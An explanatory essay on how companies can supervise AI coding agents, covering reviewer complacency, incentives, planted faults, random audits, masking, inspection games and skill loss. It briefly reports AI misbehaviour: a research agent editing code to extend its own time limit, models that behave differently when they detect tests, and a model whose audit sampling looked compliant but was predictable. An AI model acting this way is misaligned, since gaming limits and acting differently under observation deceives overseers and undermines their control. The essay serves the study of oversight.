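The company pays the larger bonus a tenth as often, so the average cost stays at $10 per reading. But at 40 readings a week, she would find a fault about every 16 weeks instead of every week and a half. Few people would work hard for a bonus that may arrive in four months, and she would have a strong reason to report harmless oddities as faults.

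Costs rise much faster if the company can see only whether the finished change is sound, not whether the reviewer repaired a fault or the agent got it right. Close reading raises the chance of a sound result by *p* × *d*, so the company must again offer $625, but now for every sound change. Nearly all changes are sound, so it pays about $622 per reading for $10 worth of effort. At a fault rate of 0.2 percent, it pays almost $6,250.

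Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they argue that careful people working with a better AI system would give the best results, but a rational company may instead delay that system, rely on it without oversight and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

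Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that more elaborate pay schemes have the same problem. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. For any rule that rewards correct results, including random spot checks and comparisons with other workers, the minimum they prove for a person indifferent to risk grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, but still has no upper limit.

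Workers may also check less without any pay scheme, because checking takes effort and most of the loss from a missed error falls on someone else. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a fully rational worker who knows how good an AI system is and can do a task by hand, delegate it to the system, or delegate it and check the result. With the payoffs from the paper's illustration, one such worker would catch 58 percent of the AI's errors when the AI is wrong 35 percent of the time, but only 21 percent when it is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the AI's error rate is below about 6 percent, the worker stops checking altogether.

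In that example, undetected errors still fall as the AI improves, from 15 percent of tasks to 8 and then 6. But results can get worse when a worker switches from manual work to delegation. The switch can be sudden, so two workers who differ only slightly in how well they spot errors may work in completely different ways. Switching can benefit the worker but hurt the employer, because a failure harms the employer more.

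Some evidence suggests that real people also save effort this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Many Claude Code users have stopped reviewing some commands. By June 2026, 62 percent had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

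The three causes call for different responses. Higher pay should help if lack of effort is the problem, but it can't do much for someone who reads carefully and still overlooks a rare fault. Quiet time for review helps a reviewer who is distracted by other tasks, but not one who rightly believes she won't be rewarded for finding anything. The Anthropic study can't separate these causes, since its testers had a rare target, other work to do and no stated reward for catching the command.

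### When checking less is right

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. In the alarm study, a malfunction disappeared after 10 seconds if nobody dealt with it. A student who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would have caught half of the malfunctions that the alarm missed, about the same share as the group with the best alarm caught. A student who looked more often would have caught more but had less time for the cursor and the fuel. On this view, people are complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy requires.

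Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to identify that strategy in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation, then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, which is some evidence of complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so.

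The result depends on the model's costs, and a realistic standard also has to allow for what the person has just seen. *Visual sampling processes revisited* repeated a classic experiment on how people watch dials, with 86 participants and modern eye-tracking equipment. Whether participants looked at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed, and they didn't look at regular intervals. A code reviewer who skims a spelling correction and then spends an hour on a refund calculation may be using her time well, even if her average reading time is short.

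To test complacency fairly, researchers therefore need to tell participants how much a missed failure, a false alarm and a minute of attention each count against them. Participants should also have enough experience of the system to judge how often it fails. Researchers should record where people look as well as what they catch, and compare both with the best strategy for the whole set of tasks. Each person also needs to encounter many failures, or researchers can't tell poor monitoring from bad luck.

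By this standard, Anthropic's testers may have behaved sensibly, because none of their own code was at risk and they may have thought that finishing the task was what mattered. Real users have more to lose. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do damage, and a developer whose time is worth $100 an hour can catch 80 percent of the damaging commands by reading each command carefully for 10 seconds. Each reading costs about 28 cents, so it is worthwhile if the average damaging command would cost more than about $350. Deleting a scratch file would cost far less than that, and deleting a production database would cost far more. A developer who approves both kinds of command after the same half-second glance is checking badly, even if her total checking time is about right.

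### Returning the task for ten minutes

A short period of manual work can improve later monitoring, as it did in a flight experiment described in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Every group caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then did the engine-instrument task by hand for 10 minutes. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly until then took over the task. A third group kept the automation throughout.

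Both groups that did the task manually for a while caught significantly more failures during the next 40 minutes of automation. Giving the task back only to poor monitors also worked, so a company could probably avoid interrupting people who are already doing well. Detection may have improved because doing the task reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or because the interruption prevented the effect of steady automation seen in 1993.

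A code reviewer could occasionally write a routine change herself, which would also help preserve her skills. But 10 minutes of coding may not have the same effect as 10 minutes of watching gauges, and the effect may not last until the next week.

### Planting faults

Planted faults make the targets a checker looks for more common. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The bursts worked mainly by making people more willing to say a target was there, so they also produced more false alarms. A code reviewer who gets planted faults may similarly object to more sound changes, and the company has to take that into account too.

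Planting errors also addresses the pay problem. Yin and colleagues propose that the company insert errors into a small random share of the work and pay a bonus for each one found. If a tenth of the reviewer's readings contain a planted error and she catches 80 percent of them, a bonus of $10/(0.1 × 0.8) = $125 makes close reading worthwhile for her. She earns the bonus about three times a week, and its size doesn't depend on how good the agent is.

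The reviewer must not be able to recognise the planted faults without reading the change properly. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes look more natural, but a company with a very good agent may have few of them. In simulations, the method reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 70 to 80 percent compared with other methods. The simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so it is not yet known how much real reviewers would improve.

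Four planted faults a week would leave the reviewer with 36 readings for real changes instead of 40. She would find more real faults only if her catch rate rose by more than a ninth, for example from 60 to at least 67 percent. Even without such a rise, the company would learn her actual catch rate, which all the earlier formulas depend on. After 25 weeks it would have 100 results, enough to measure a rate of 80 percent to within about 8 points. Before a change takes effect, the company must also remove every planted fault she missed.

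### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested incentives on real people. They first show why a rational person would rely on AI too much. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β and working out the answer takes effort worth λ, the person should accept the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is at least

her own chance − λ/(γ + β).

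If a person earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out the answer herself at 1 penny, she should accept an AI system's answer even when the system is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then chose to accept the answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had worked it out themselves. The third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but got a bonus of 6 pence for independent answers only when the AI's confidence was low.

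| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Many people who could earn a bonus on every image chose to "solve" the image and then entered the AI's answer. The targeted bonus seemed to help on images where people were better than the AI. But the gain was only a quarter of a standard deviation, and Holstein and colleagues' statistical weighting makes it look more certain than an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 would. People with that bonus also worked more slowly, so they probably gave fewer correct answers in total than the group with no bonus.

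A company that rewards its reviewer for disagreeing with the agent should expect more disagreement, but not necessarily fewer faults. A bonus for finding confirmed faults is harder to game, particularly if it is paid for finding faults the company planted.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring as another cause of over-reliance. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The remedy is to have them commit to an answer before they see the system's.

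In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they relied on AI, including having them decide first and having them wait for the AI's answer. The 199 participants had to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away, but people liked the most effective ones least. In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues tested having people decide first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

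Deciding before seeing the subordinate's answer makes reviewers more independent, but whether that improves the result depends on who is better at the task. It could make results worse when the subordinate is very reliable, because most disagreements are then the reviewer's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that people already gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. In their study, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with its prediction.

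Before reading a code change, a reviewer can write down two or three cases it must handle, then run them as tests. If she has noted that a refund of $10.005 should round up, her test will catch a plausible-looking change that rounds it down, even when she is tired.

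## How lighter checking hides errors

Suppose the coding agent has improved until only 1 percent of its changes contain a fault, and the company cuts close reading to a random 5 percent, or 10 of the 200 changes a week. Then the supplier replaces the model and the fault rate rises to 4 percent. The reviewer may not notice for a month or more, even if she reads those 10 changes as carefully as ever.

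### How long a decline stays hidden

In four weeks she reads 40 changes. If she never misses a fault, the chance that she finds no faults in them is 0.96⁴⁰, or 20 percent. If she catches half of the faults she reads, the chance is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45 percent. In that time the agent submits about 32 faulty changes, and about 30 of them take effect without her reading them.

Each fault comes to light with probability *s* × *d*, where *s* is the share of changes she reads and *d* is her catch rate. On average,

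(1 − *sd*)/(*sd*)

faults take effect before she finds one. With *s* at 5 percent, that is 19 faults if she never misses one and 39 if she catches half. The fault rate does not appear in the formula. She will catch a worse agent sooner, but only because it produces its 19 faults faster.

Finding one fault doesn't establish a decline, either. Even at the old rate of 1 percent, she has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one fault in 40 changes, so reacting to every fault would cause a false alarm every two or three months. If she waits for two faults within four weeks, a false alarm occurs in only 6 percent of four-week periods. But then she has only a 48 percent chance of noticing the rise to 4 percent in its first four weeks, even if she catches every fault in the changes she checks.

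Some deficiencies, such as a permission that the agent set too broadly, remain until someone finds them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of finding one over *c* audits as 1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)^*c*, where an auditor inspects *m* of *n* items each time and catches a share *d* of the deficiencies in them. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 items and catches 80 percent of the deficiencies in them has a 32 percent chance of finding a given deficiency in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three. The formula assumes that each audit is an independent chance to find the deficiency. If she instead can never recognise 20 percent of deficiencies but always catches the rest when she inspects them, she finds only 63 percent over three audits and can't find more than 80 percent over any number of audits.

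### Checks that look only at the result

A supervisor can also save time by checking every result but not how the subordinate reached it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology lab that tested coding agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the lab's tolerance, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the researchers looked at its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the group instead of averaging across all the flies, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

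Checking only the output would have added a success to the agent's record for a method that could easily fail on the next batch of flies. Shallow checks therefore let errors through and make the agent look more competent than it is, which then seems to justify checking even less.

Reading an agent's steps is slow, though. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Reading those messages would take about half an hour, as long as one of the reviewer's close readings. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong. A reasonable compromise is to check only the results of most work and trace the method for a few pieces picked at random. The reviewer would then learn how often bad work passes the quick check.

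### Masking

Developers often fix an agent's faults as they come across them, before anyone has counted. If the agent gets a share σ of its work right and people correct a share *c* of the errors, the share that is right in the end is

σ + (1 − σ)*c*.

In Azevedo's example, the agent gets two-thirds of the work right unaided (σ = 0.667) and checking corrects 70 percent of its errors (*c* = 0.7), so 90 percent of the finished work is right. A manager who judged the agent by the finished work would overestimate its accuracy by 35 percent (0.90/0.667 = 1.35). If she then stopped the corrections because the results looked good, errors would rise from one in ten to one in three.

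That ratio understates the effect of masking for a strong agent, because the fault rate determines how much checking is worthwhile. If an agent gets 95 percent of its work right, the same corrections raise the apparent figure to 98.5 percent, a ratio of only 1.04, but they cut the apparent fault rate from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. Corrections at that rate hide 70 percent of the faults whatever the agent's competence.

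Masking also hides a decline in the agent's work. If colleagues correct 70 percent of its faults and its fault rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the rate in finished work rises only from 1.5 to 3 percent. If they respond by correcting 85 percent, the rate stays at 1.5 percent. They would be working much harder, but a manager who looked only at finished work would see no reason to investigate.

To count faults before correction, the company has to keep each change as the agent submitted it, alongside the final version. Version control makes this easy for code, as long as people don't edit the agent's work before saving it. Someone still has to separate corrections of faults from changes made for taste, such as renaming a variable. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave agents 36 percent too much authority, though that figure may not apply to a real company.

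### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a record with no corrections covers only the work that somebody checked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him, and judges don't release defendants at random.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem at a company that made small loans. The company knew which of its borrowers had repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applications, and an AI system would have approved 650, including 550 of the same ones. If 33 of those 550 borrowers defaulted, the AI system's default rate could be as low as about 5 percent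 (33/650) or as high as about 20 percent (133/650), depending on the 100 applicants whom only the AI system would have approved. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range. D'Amour explains a recent method that narrows it somewhat by combining the records of two groups of decision-makers, such as loan officers who follow stricter rules and those who follow looser ones.

A code reviewer can learn about the changes she normally leaves unread more easily than the lender can learn about the applicants it rejects. She only has to read one of those changes, while the lender would have to lend the applicants money.

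### Weighting the checks

Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes, 200 risky and 800 routine. The reviewer reads all the risky ones and finds 30 faulty, then reads a random 40 of the routine ones and finds 1 faulty. How many of the 1,000 changes are faulty?

Counting only the faults she found gives 31, which assumes that the 760 unread changes have no faults. Applying the fault rate of everything she read (31/240, or 13 percent) to all 1,000 changes gives 129, which assumes that the unread changes are as risky as the ones she chose to read. The better method weights each fault by one divided by the probability that she would read that change. She read every risky change, so the 30 faults she found there count once each. She read one in 20 of the routine changes, so the one fault she found there counts 20 times. The estimate is 30 + 20 = 50.

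This method, called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, is right on average but can be far off in any one case. With one fault in 40 changes, the 95 percent interval for the routine fault rate runs from about 0.1 to 13 percent, so the total could be anywhere from 31 to about 135. A second routine fault would have raised her estimate from 50 to 70. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) points out that small audit probabilities produce these large weights, and uses a version that divides by the weights actually drawn. For example, if each of the 800 routine changes has a 5 percent chance of an audit and 50 are audited instead of the expected 40, each fault counts for 800/50 = 16 changes. The resulting estimates are slightly less accurate on average but vary less.

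A plain average of the checked work doesn't have this problem, but it stays wrong however much evidence arrives. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this with an example in which auditors check every case in one half of the work and only a few in the other. Suppose they check 5 percent of the second half, and one option scores 25 percent in the first half and 100 percent in the second. Its true average is 62.5 percent, but the average of its audited cases settles at about 29 percent. A company using that average to choose between two agents could keep preferring the worse one indefinitely.

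Weighting also matters when a model selects what a person reviews. If the reviewer reads only the changes that a screening model flags, she learns how many of its flags are false alarms but nothing about the faults it misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends that a person read every record the model flags or finds ambiguous, plus a random sample of the rest. The share of the model's decisions that the person overturns in that sample is used to correct for the records nobody read. The sample has to be fairly large, because misses are rare. In one of the paper's tests, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, too few for the method to produce a conclusion.

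### Evidence from tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run both kinds of check for decades. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people underpay, and it separately audits suspicious returns to collect money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population and let each method choose 600 returns a year. They then compared how much tax each method found and how well it estimated the average underpayment:

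| Method of choosing returns | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, favouring risky returns, with weighting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The first two methods used a model trained on the audited returns to estimate the results for the unaudited ones. Auditing only the riskiest returns biased the estimate by 16.4 percent. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the bias to 6.1 percent and cost about 5 percent of the revenue, a loss small enough to be due to chance.

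The third method was almost unbiased, but its estimates varied so much that a single estimate would often have been further from the truth than one from a biased method. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error was about 10 percent when a tenth of the audits were chosen at random, 15 percent when all were, 19 percent when only the riskiest returns were checked, and 31 percent for the weighted method. Henderson and colleagues still favour unbiased methods, because a public agency has to defend its figures and cannot guarantee that a model's errors will stay small. A company that only wants to know whether its agent is getting worse could reasonably accept some bias in return for steadier estimates.

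Reviewers can miss faults in the work they check, and choosing that work at random doesn't prevent this. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the IRS adjusts its random audit results to account for underpayment that examiners didn't detect. This raises the estimate for individual taxpayers from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, which implies that the examiners found only about 52 percent of the underpayment. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why so much goes undetected.

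In the coding example, if the reviewer catches 80 percent of faults, the estimate rises from 50 faulty changes to about 63. If she catches 90 percent of faults in risky changes but only 50 percent in routine ones, where she expects to find nothing, the estimate rises to 73, and most of the extra faults are in the routine changes.

### How many random audits to require

Weighting works only if every change has some chance of an audit. If the reviewer never reads documentation changes, weighting can't recover their fault rate. And because she no longer collects results for them, she won't see any bad ones that would prompt her to resume checking. A company therefore needs a minimum audit rate for every kind of work, including work with a perfect record.

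That minimum can depend on how much damage the company is willing to accept before it finds a fault. Let *L* be the average loss from a fault and *B* the total loss that the company will accept, on average, before the first discovery. Since (1 − *sd*)/(*sd*) faults take effect before then, the audit rate must be at least

*s* = *L*/(*d*(*B* + *L*)).

With a catch rate of 80 percent and a limit of $10,000 for each kind of work, the minimums are:

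| Kind of change | Loss per fault | Minimum audit rate | Readings a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (150 a week) | $500 | 6% | 9 |
| Payments and database (50 a week) | $5,000 | 42% | 21 |

The two minimums take up 30 of her 40 weekly readings and leave 10 for changes that look suspicious. The calculation doesn't use the agent's fault rate, so a good record is no reason to go below the minimum. The fault rate does affect how long the company goes between losses, and a very good agent may take years to reach the $10,000.

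The $10,000 limit applies to the average loss before the first discovery. About one time in 20, the loss will be around three times as large. If a single fault costs more than $40,000, the average will exceed $10,000 even if the reviewer reads every change, because she misses one fault in five. For work like that, the company needs a better reviewer or a way to limit the damage, such as backups.

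The company can instead set the audit share by deciding how quickly it wants to detect a decline. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault among *N* changes when the fault rate is *e*, it must audit a share of about 3/(*Nde*), by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for clean records. For a 4 percent fault rate and four weeks of work, that share is 12 percent of all changes, or 23 a week. To detect the decline within one week, the company would have to audit 47 percent.

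An ordinary program should draw the sample, because language models are bad at choosing at random. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked four models to send about 1 percent of customer requests, chosen at random, to a person for review. GPT-6 Sol sent roughly the right number, so a manager who looked only at the rate would have thought it was following the policy, but its choices were predictable from details of the requests. The other three rarely sent any. In one test with 1,008 requests, they sent none, two and four, when about ten would have been right. All four models followed the policy almost perfectly when each request came with a random number, so a model can carry out a random audit policy if it doesn't have to produce the randomness itself.

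### When the subordinate expects a check

An agent's good record under close checking may be weak evidence of how it will perform under lighter checking, because the agent may work less carefully when it expects no review.

Developers train models on graders' judgements, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, cite research showing that training on human ratings pushes models towards plausible wrong answers instead of admissions of doubt, and that accuracy tests encourage guessing. Passi and Singh describe a research agent built by Sakana AI. When its experiments overran their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Some models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence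 of how they will behave at work.

None of this means that an agent with a good record is probably hiding something. An agent that guesses may guess just as often when nobody is checking, and its record then fairly reflects its work. To find out, the reviewer can compare changes that the agent had reason to think she would read with changes that she picked at random after it had submitted them. Both groups must contain the same kind of change, because otherwise a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference in conduct. If the fault rate were 2 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, 100 changes from each would contain 2 and 10 faults on average, and a gap that large would seldom arise by chance. If she read nine randomly picked routine changes a week, she would need about 11 weeks to reach 100.

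Audits of real work are better than special tests for finding the errors that lighter checking hides, because they give the agent fewer signs that it is being checked. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits triggered by warning signs, so that agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked. Triggered audits find more faults, but only random ones show how the agent behaves when there are no warning signs.

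### How much checking deters misconduct

If a subordinate responds to consequences, the company can also try to make misconduct a bad bet. Inspection games, which researchers developed in the 1960s for arms control, treat checking as a contest between an inspector and someone who may break the rules. Let *G* be the gain from a violation that nobody detects and *S* the loss from one that somebody does. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that compliance is the better choice when the chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + *G*/*S*). In terms of the audit rate and the catch rate, this means

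*sd* > *G*/(*G* + *S*).

If the sanction for a violation is four times the gain, the chance of detection must exceed 20 percent to deter it. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of violations must therefore audit more than a quarter of the work. At the 6 percent minimum audit rate for routine changes, the sanction would have to be more than 20 times the gain. An audit rate high enough to measure honest mistakes may therefore be much too low to deter deliberate violations.

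Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare if the share of passengers checked is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, that share is 5 percent. Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule. In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspection, but in 1997 they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them, whereas the formula assumes that nobody can see a check coming.

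Avenhaus also notes that inspections should be most frequent where violators gain the most. For the coding agent, this may be on tasks with tests that are hard to pass honestly, which are not necessarily the payments and database changes where faults do the most damage. A company worried about the agent's conduct should therefore set a higher minimum audit rate for tasks with such tests, even if faults in them do little damage.

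A harsher penalty can also weaken the checking itself. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues model two AI systems, a solver that may cut corners and an auditor that decides whether to inspect its work. If the penalty for the solver rises, it misbehaves less. The auditor then finds less and inspects less often, and misbehaviour becomes worthwhile again. At the balance point, the share of honest work is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

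With values of 10, 1 and 2, that is 9/12, or 75 percent. The solver's penalty does not appear in this calculation, so making it harsher would reduce only the amount of auditing. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues adjusted both systems' rewards during training, which cut false claims in a small coding model's work by up to 52 percent. A company with a human reviewer can more simply fix the audit rate in advance, so that she keeps auditing even when she stops finding anything. In a related game, Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly commits to a policy can achieve full compliance where one who decides each time cannot.

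It is less clear what counts as a sanction for an AI agent. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) models repeated monitoring in which the supervisor can revoke an agent's permissions, confine it to a sandbox or retrain it. Retraining can change how the agent behaves. Revoking a permission limits the damage, but if the agent has no memory of past reviews and its training has ended, the penalty deters it only if it knows about the rule and takes it into account. For an agent that isn't deterred, the inspection formula is a poor guide to how much to audit, and the company should base the audit rate on how much damage it can accept.

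## Taking over after long periods of light supervision

Finding a problem helps only if someone can deal with it. Suppose the coding agent merges a routine change that nobody reads, and the company starts refunding some customers twice. The reviewer has to notice the problem, understand what the change did, decide whether to undo or repair it, and carry out her decision. If the fault causes 20 duplicate refunds a minute and the four steps take her 30, 40, 10 and 5 minutes, the company makes 1,700 duplicate refunds. An alarm that cut the first step to 5 minutes would prevent 500 of them, while a faster way to undo changes would prevent at most 100.

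Light supervision can slow every step of taking over, because the reviewer hasn't been following the agent's work and may be out of practice at doing it herself. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

People notice less when they have little to do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more when automation was high and they did not interact with it. The paper also recounts the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were preoccupied with a red cockpit light, so they did not notice that the autopilot had switched off and the plane was gradually losing height.

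Even short waits can slow people down. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 people watch a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each significant change it made was correct. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, people responded more slowly and had been looking around the display less. The study is small, and its waits were far shorter than the weeks that may pass between a code reviewer's interventions.

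People who notice a problem still have to make sense of it. Gouraud and colleagues cite research in which air traffic controllers who only watched traffic, instead of directing it, were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft and slow to answer questions about the traffic. The code reviewer has a similar difficulty if the double refunds come from several changes that she never read.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this loss of situation awareness in people who did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding what is happening and anticipating what will happen next. When the system failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most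 likely cause was the shift from working on the problem to receiving information. If so, giving the reviewer a fuller report of the agent's changes may help less than having her make some of the decisions.

In an older experiment that Gouraud and colleagues cite, people who had been removed from control of a system also responded more slowly and less accurately than people who had stayed in control.

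### Better routine work, worse recovery

Much of this research fits a pattern called the lumberjack effect (taller trees fall harder), in which more automation improves routine performance but leaves people performing worse when the automation fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 studies and found this pattern, along with lower workload and less awareness of the situation. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

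Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often failures happen. Suppose letting the agent merge routine changes saves the reviewer 10 hours a month but adds 4 hours to each recovery. If only her time matters, the company gains when there are fewer than 2.5 failures a month. But if customers can't pay while she works, and each extra hour of recovery therefore costs as much as 10 hours of her time, the company gains only when failures happen less than once every four months.

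Few of the 18 studies involved professional operators doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They also doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable.

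Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study did not properly test their claim. A fair test needs automation that clearly helps with routine work, followed by a failure that operators must handle themselves. The trade-off is well supported for laboratory tasks, but it remains uncertain for experienced professionals until someone runs such a test with them. An experienced code reviewer is more like the nuclear operators than like a volunteer who has just learned the task.

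### How long drivers need

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving. In a car with conditional automation, the driver may do something other than drive but must take over when the car signals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, put the average takeover time at about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were using a handheld device.

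Some drivers take much longer than those averages. In 2017 Eriksson and Stanton timed 26 drivers taking back control in a simulator, under no time pressure. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading, but the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 83 metres in 2.7 seconds and almost 800 metres in 26. If a designer allows only the average time, many drivers won't have enough time to take over.

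Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after control returned to them.

It is less clear how far drivers disengage when they still have to supervise the car. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, but in others their mental workload was similar to when they drove manually.

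A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but a code reviewer may have to read for hours to find it. The reviewer's company can measure her takeover time by introducing a fault into a test copy of its software, without telling her when, and timing each of the four steps.

### When the skill itself fades

A reviewer who returns from a two-week holiday doesn't know what the agent has done recently, but she can catch up by reading its work. If she hasn't diagnosed a database fault for two years, she may read everything and still not find the cause of a new one. More warning before a takeover gives her time to catch up, but it does little to restore lost skill.

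The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

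The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). After they had it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 percent. That was 2.9 points better than the same doctors' rate without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than their rate before it was introduced, though the 3.1-point difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues note that trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have come to rely on it. A company could make the same mistake if it switched off a screening model for a week and counted every extra fault its reviewers missed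 as evidence of the model's benefit.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients were being examined. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

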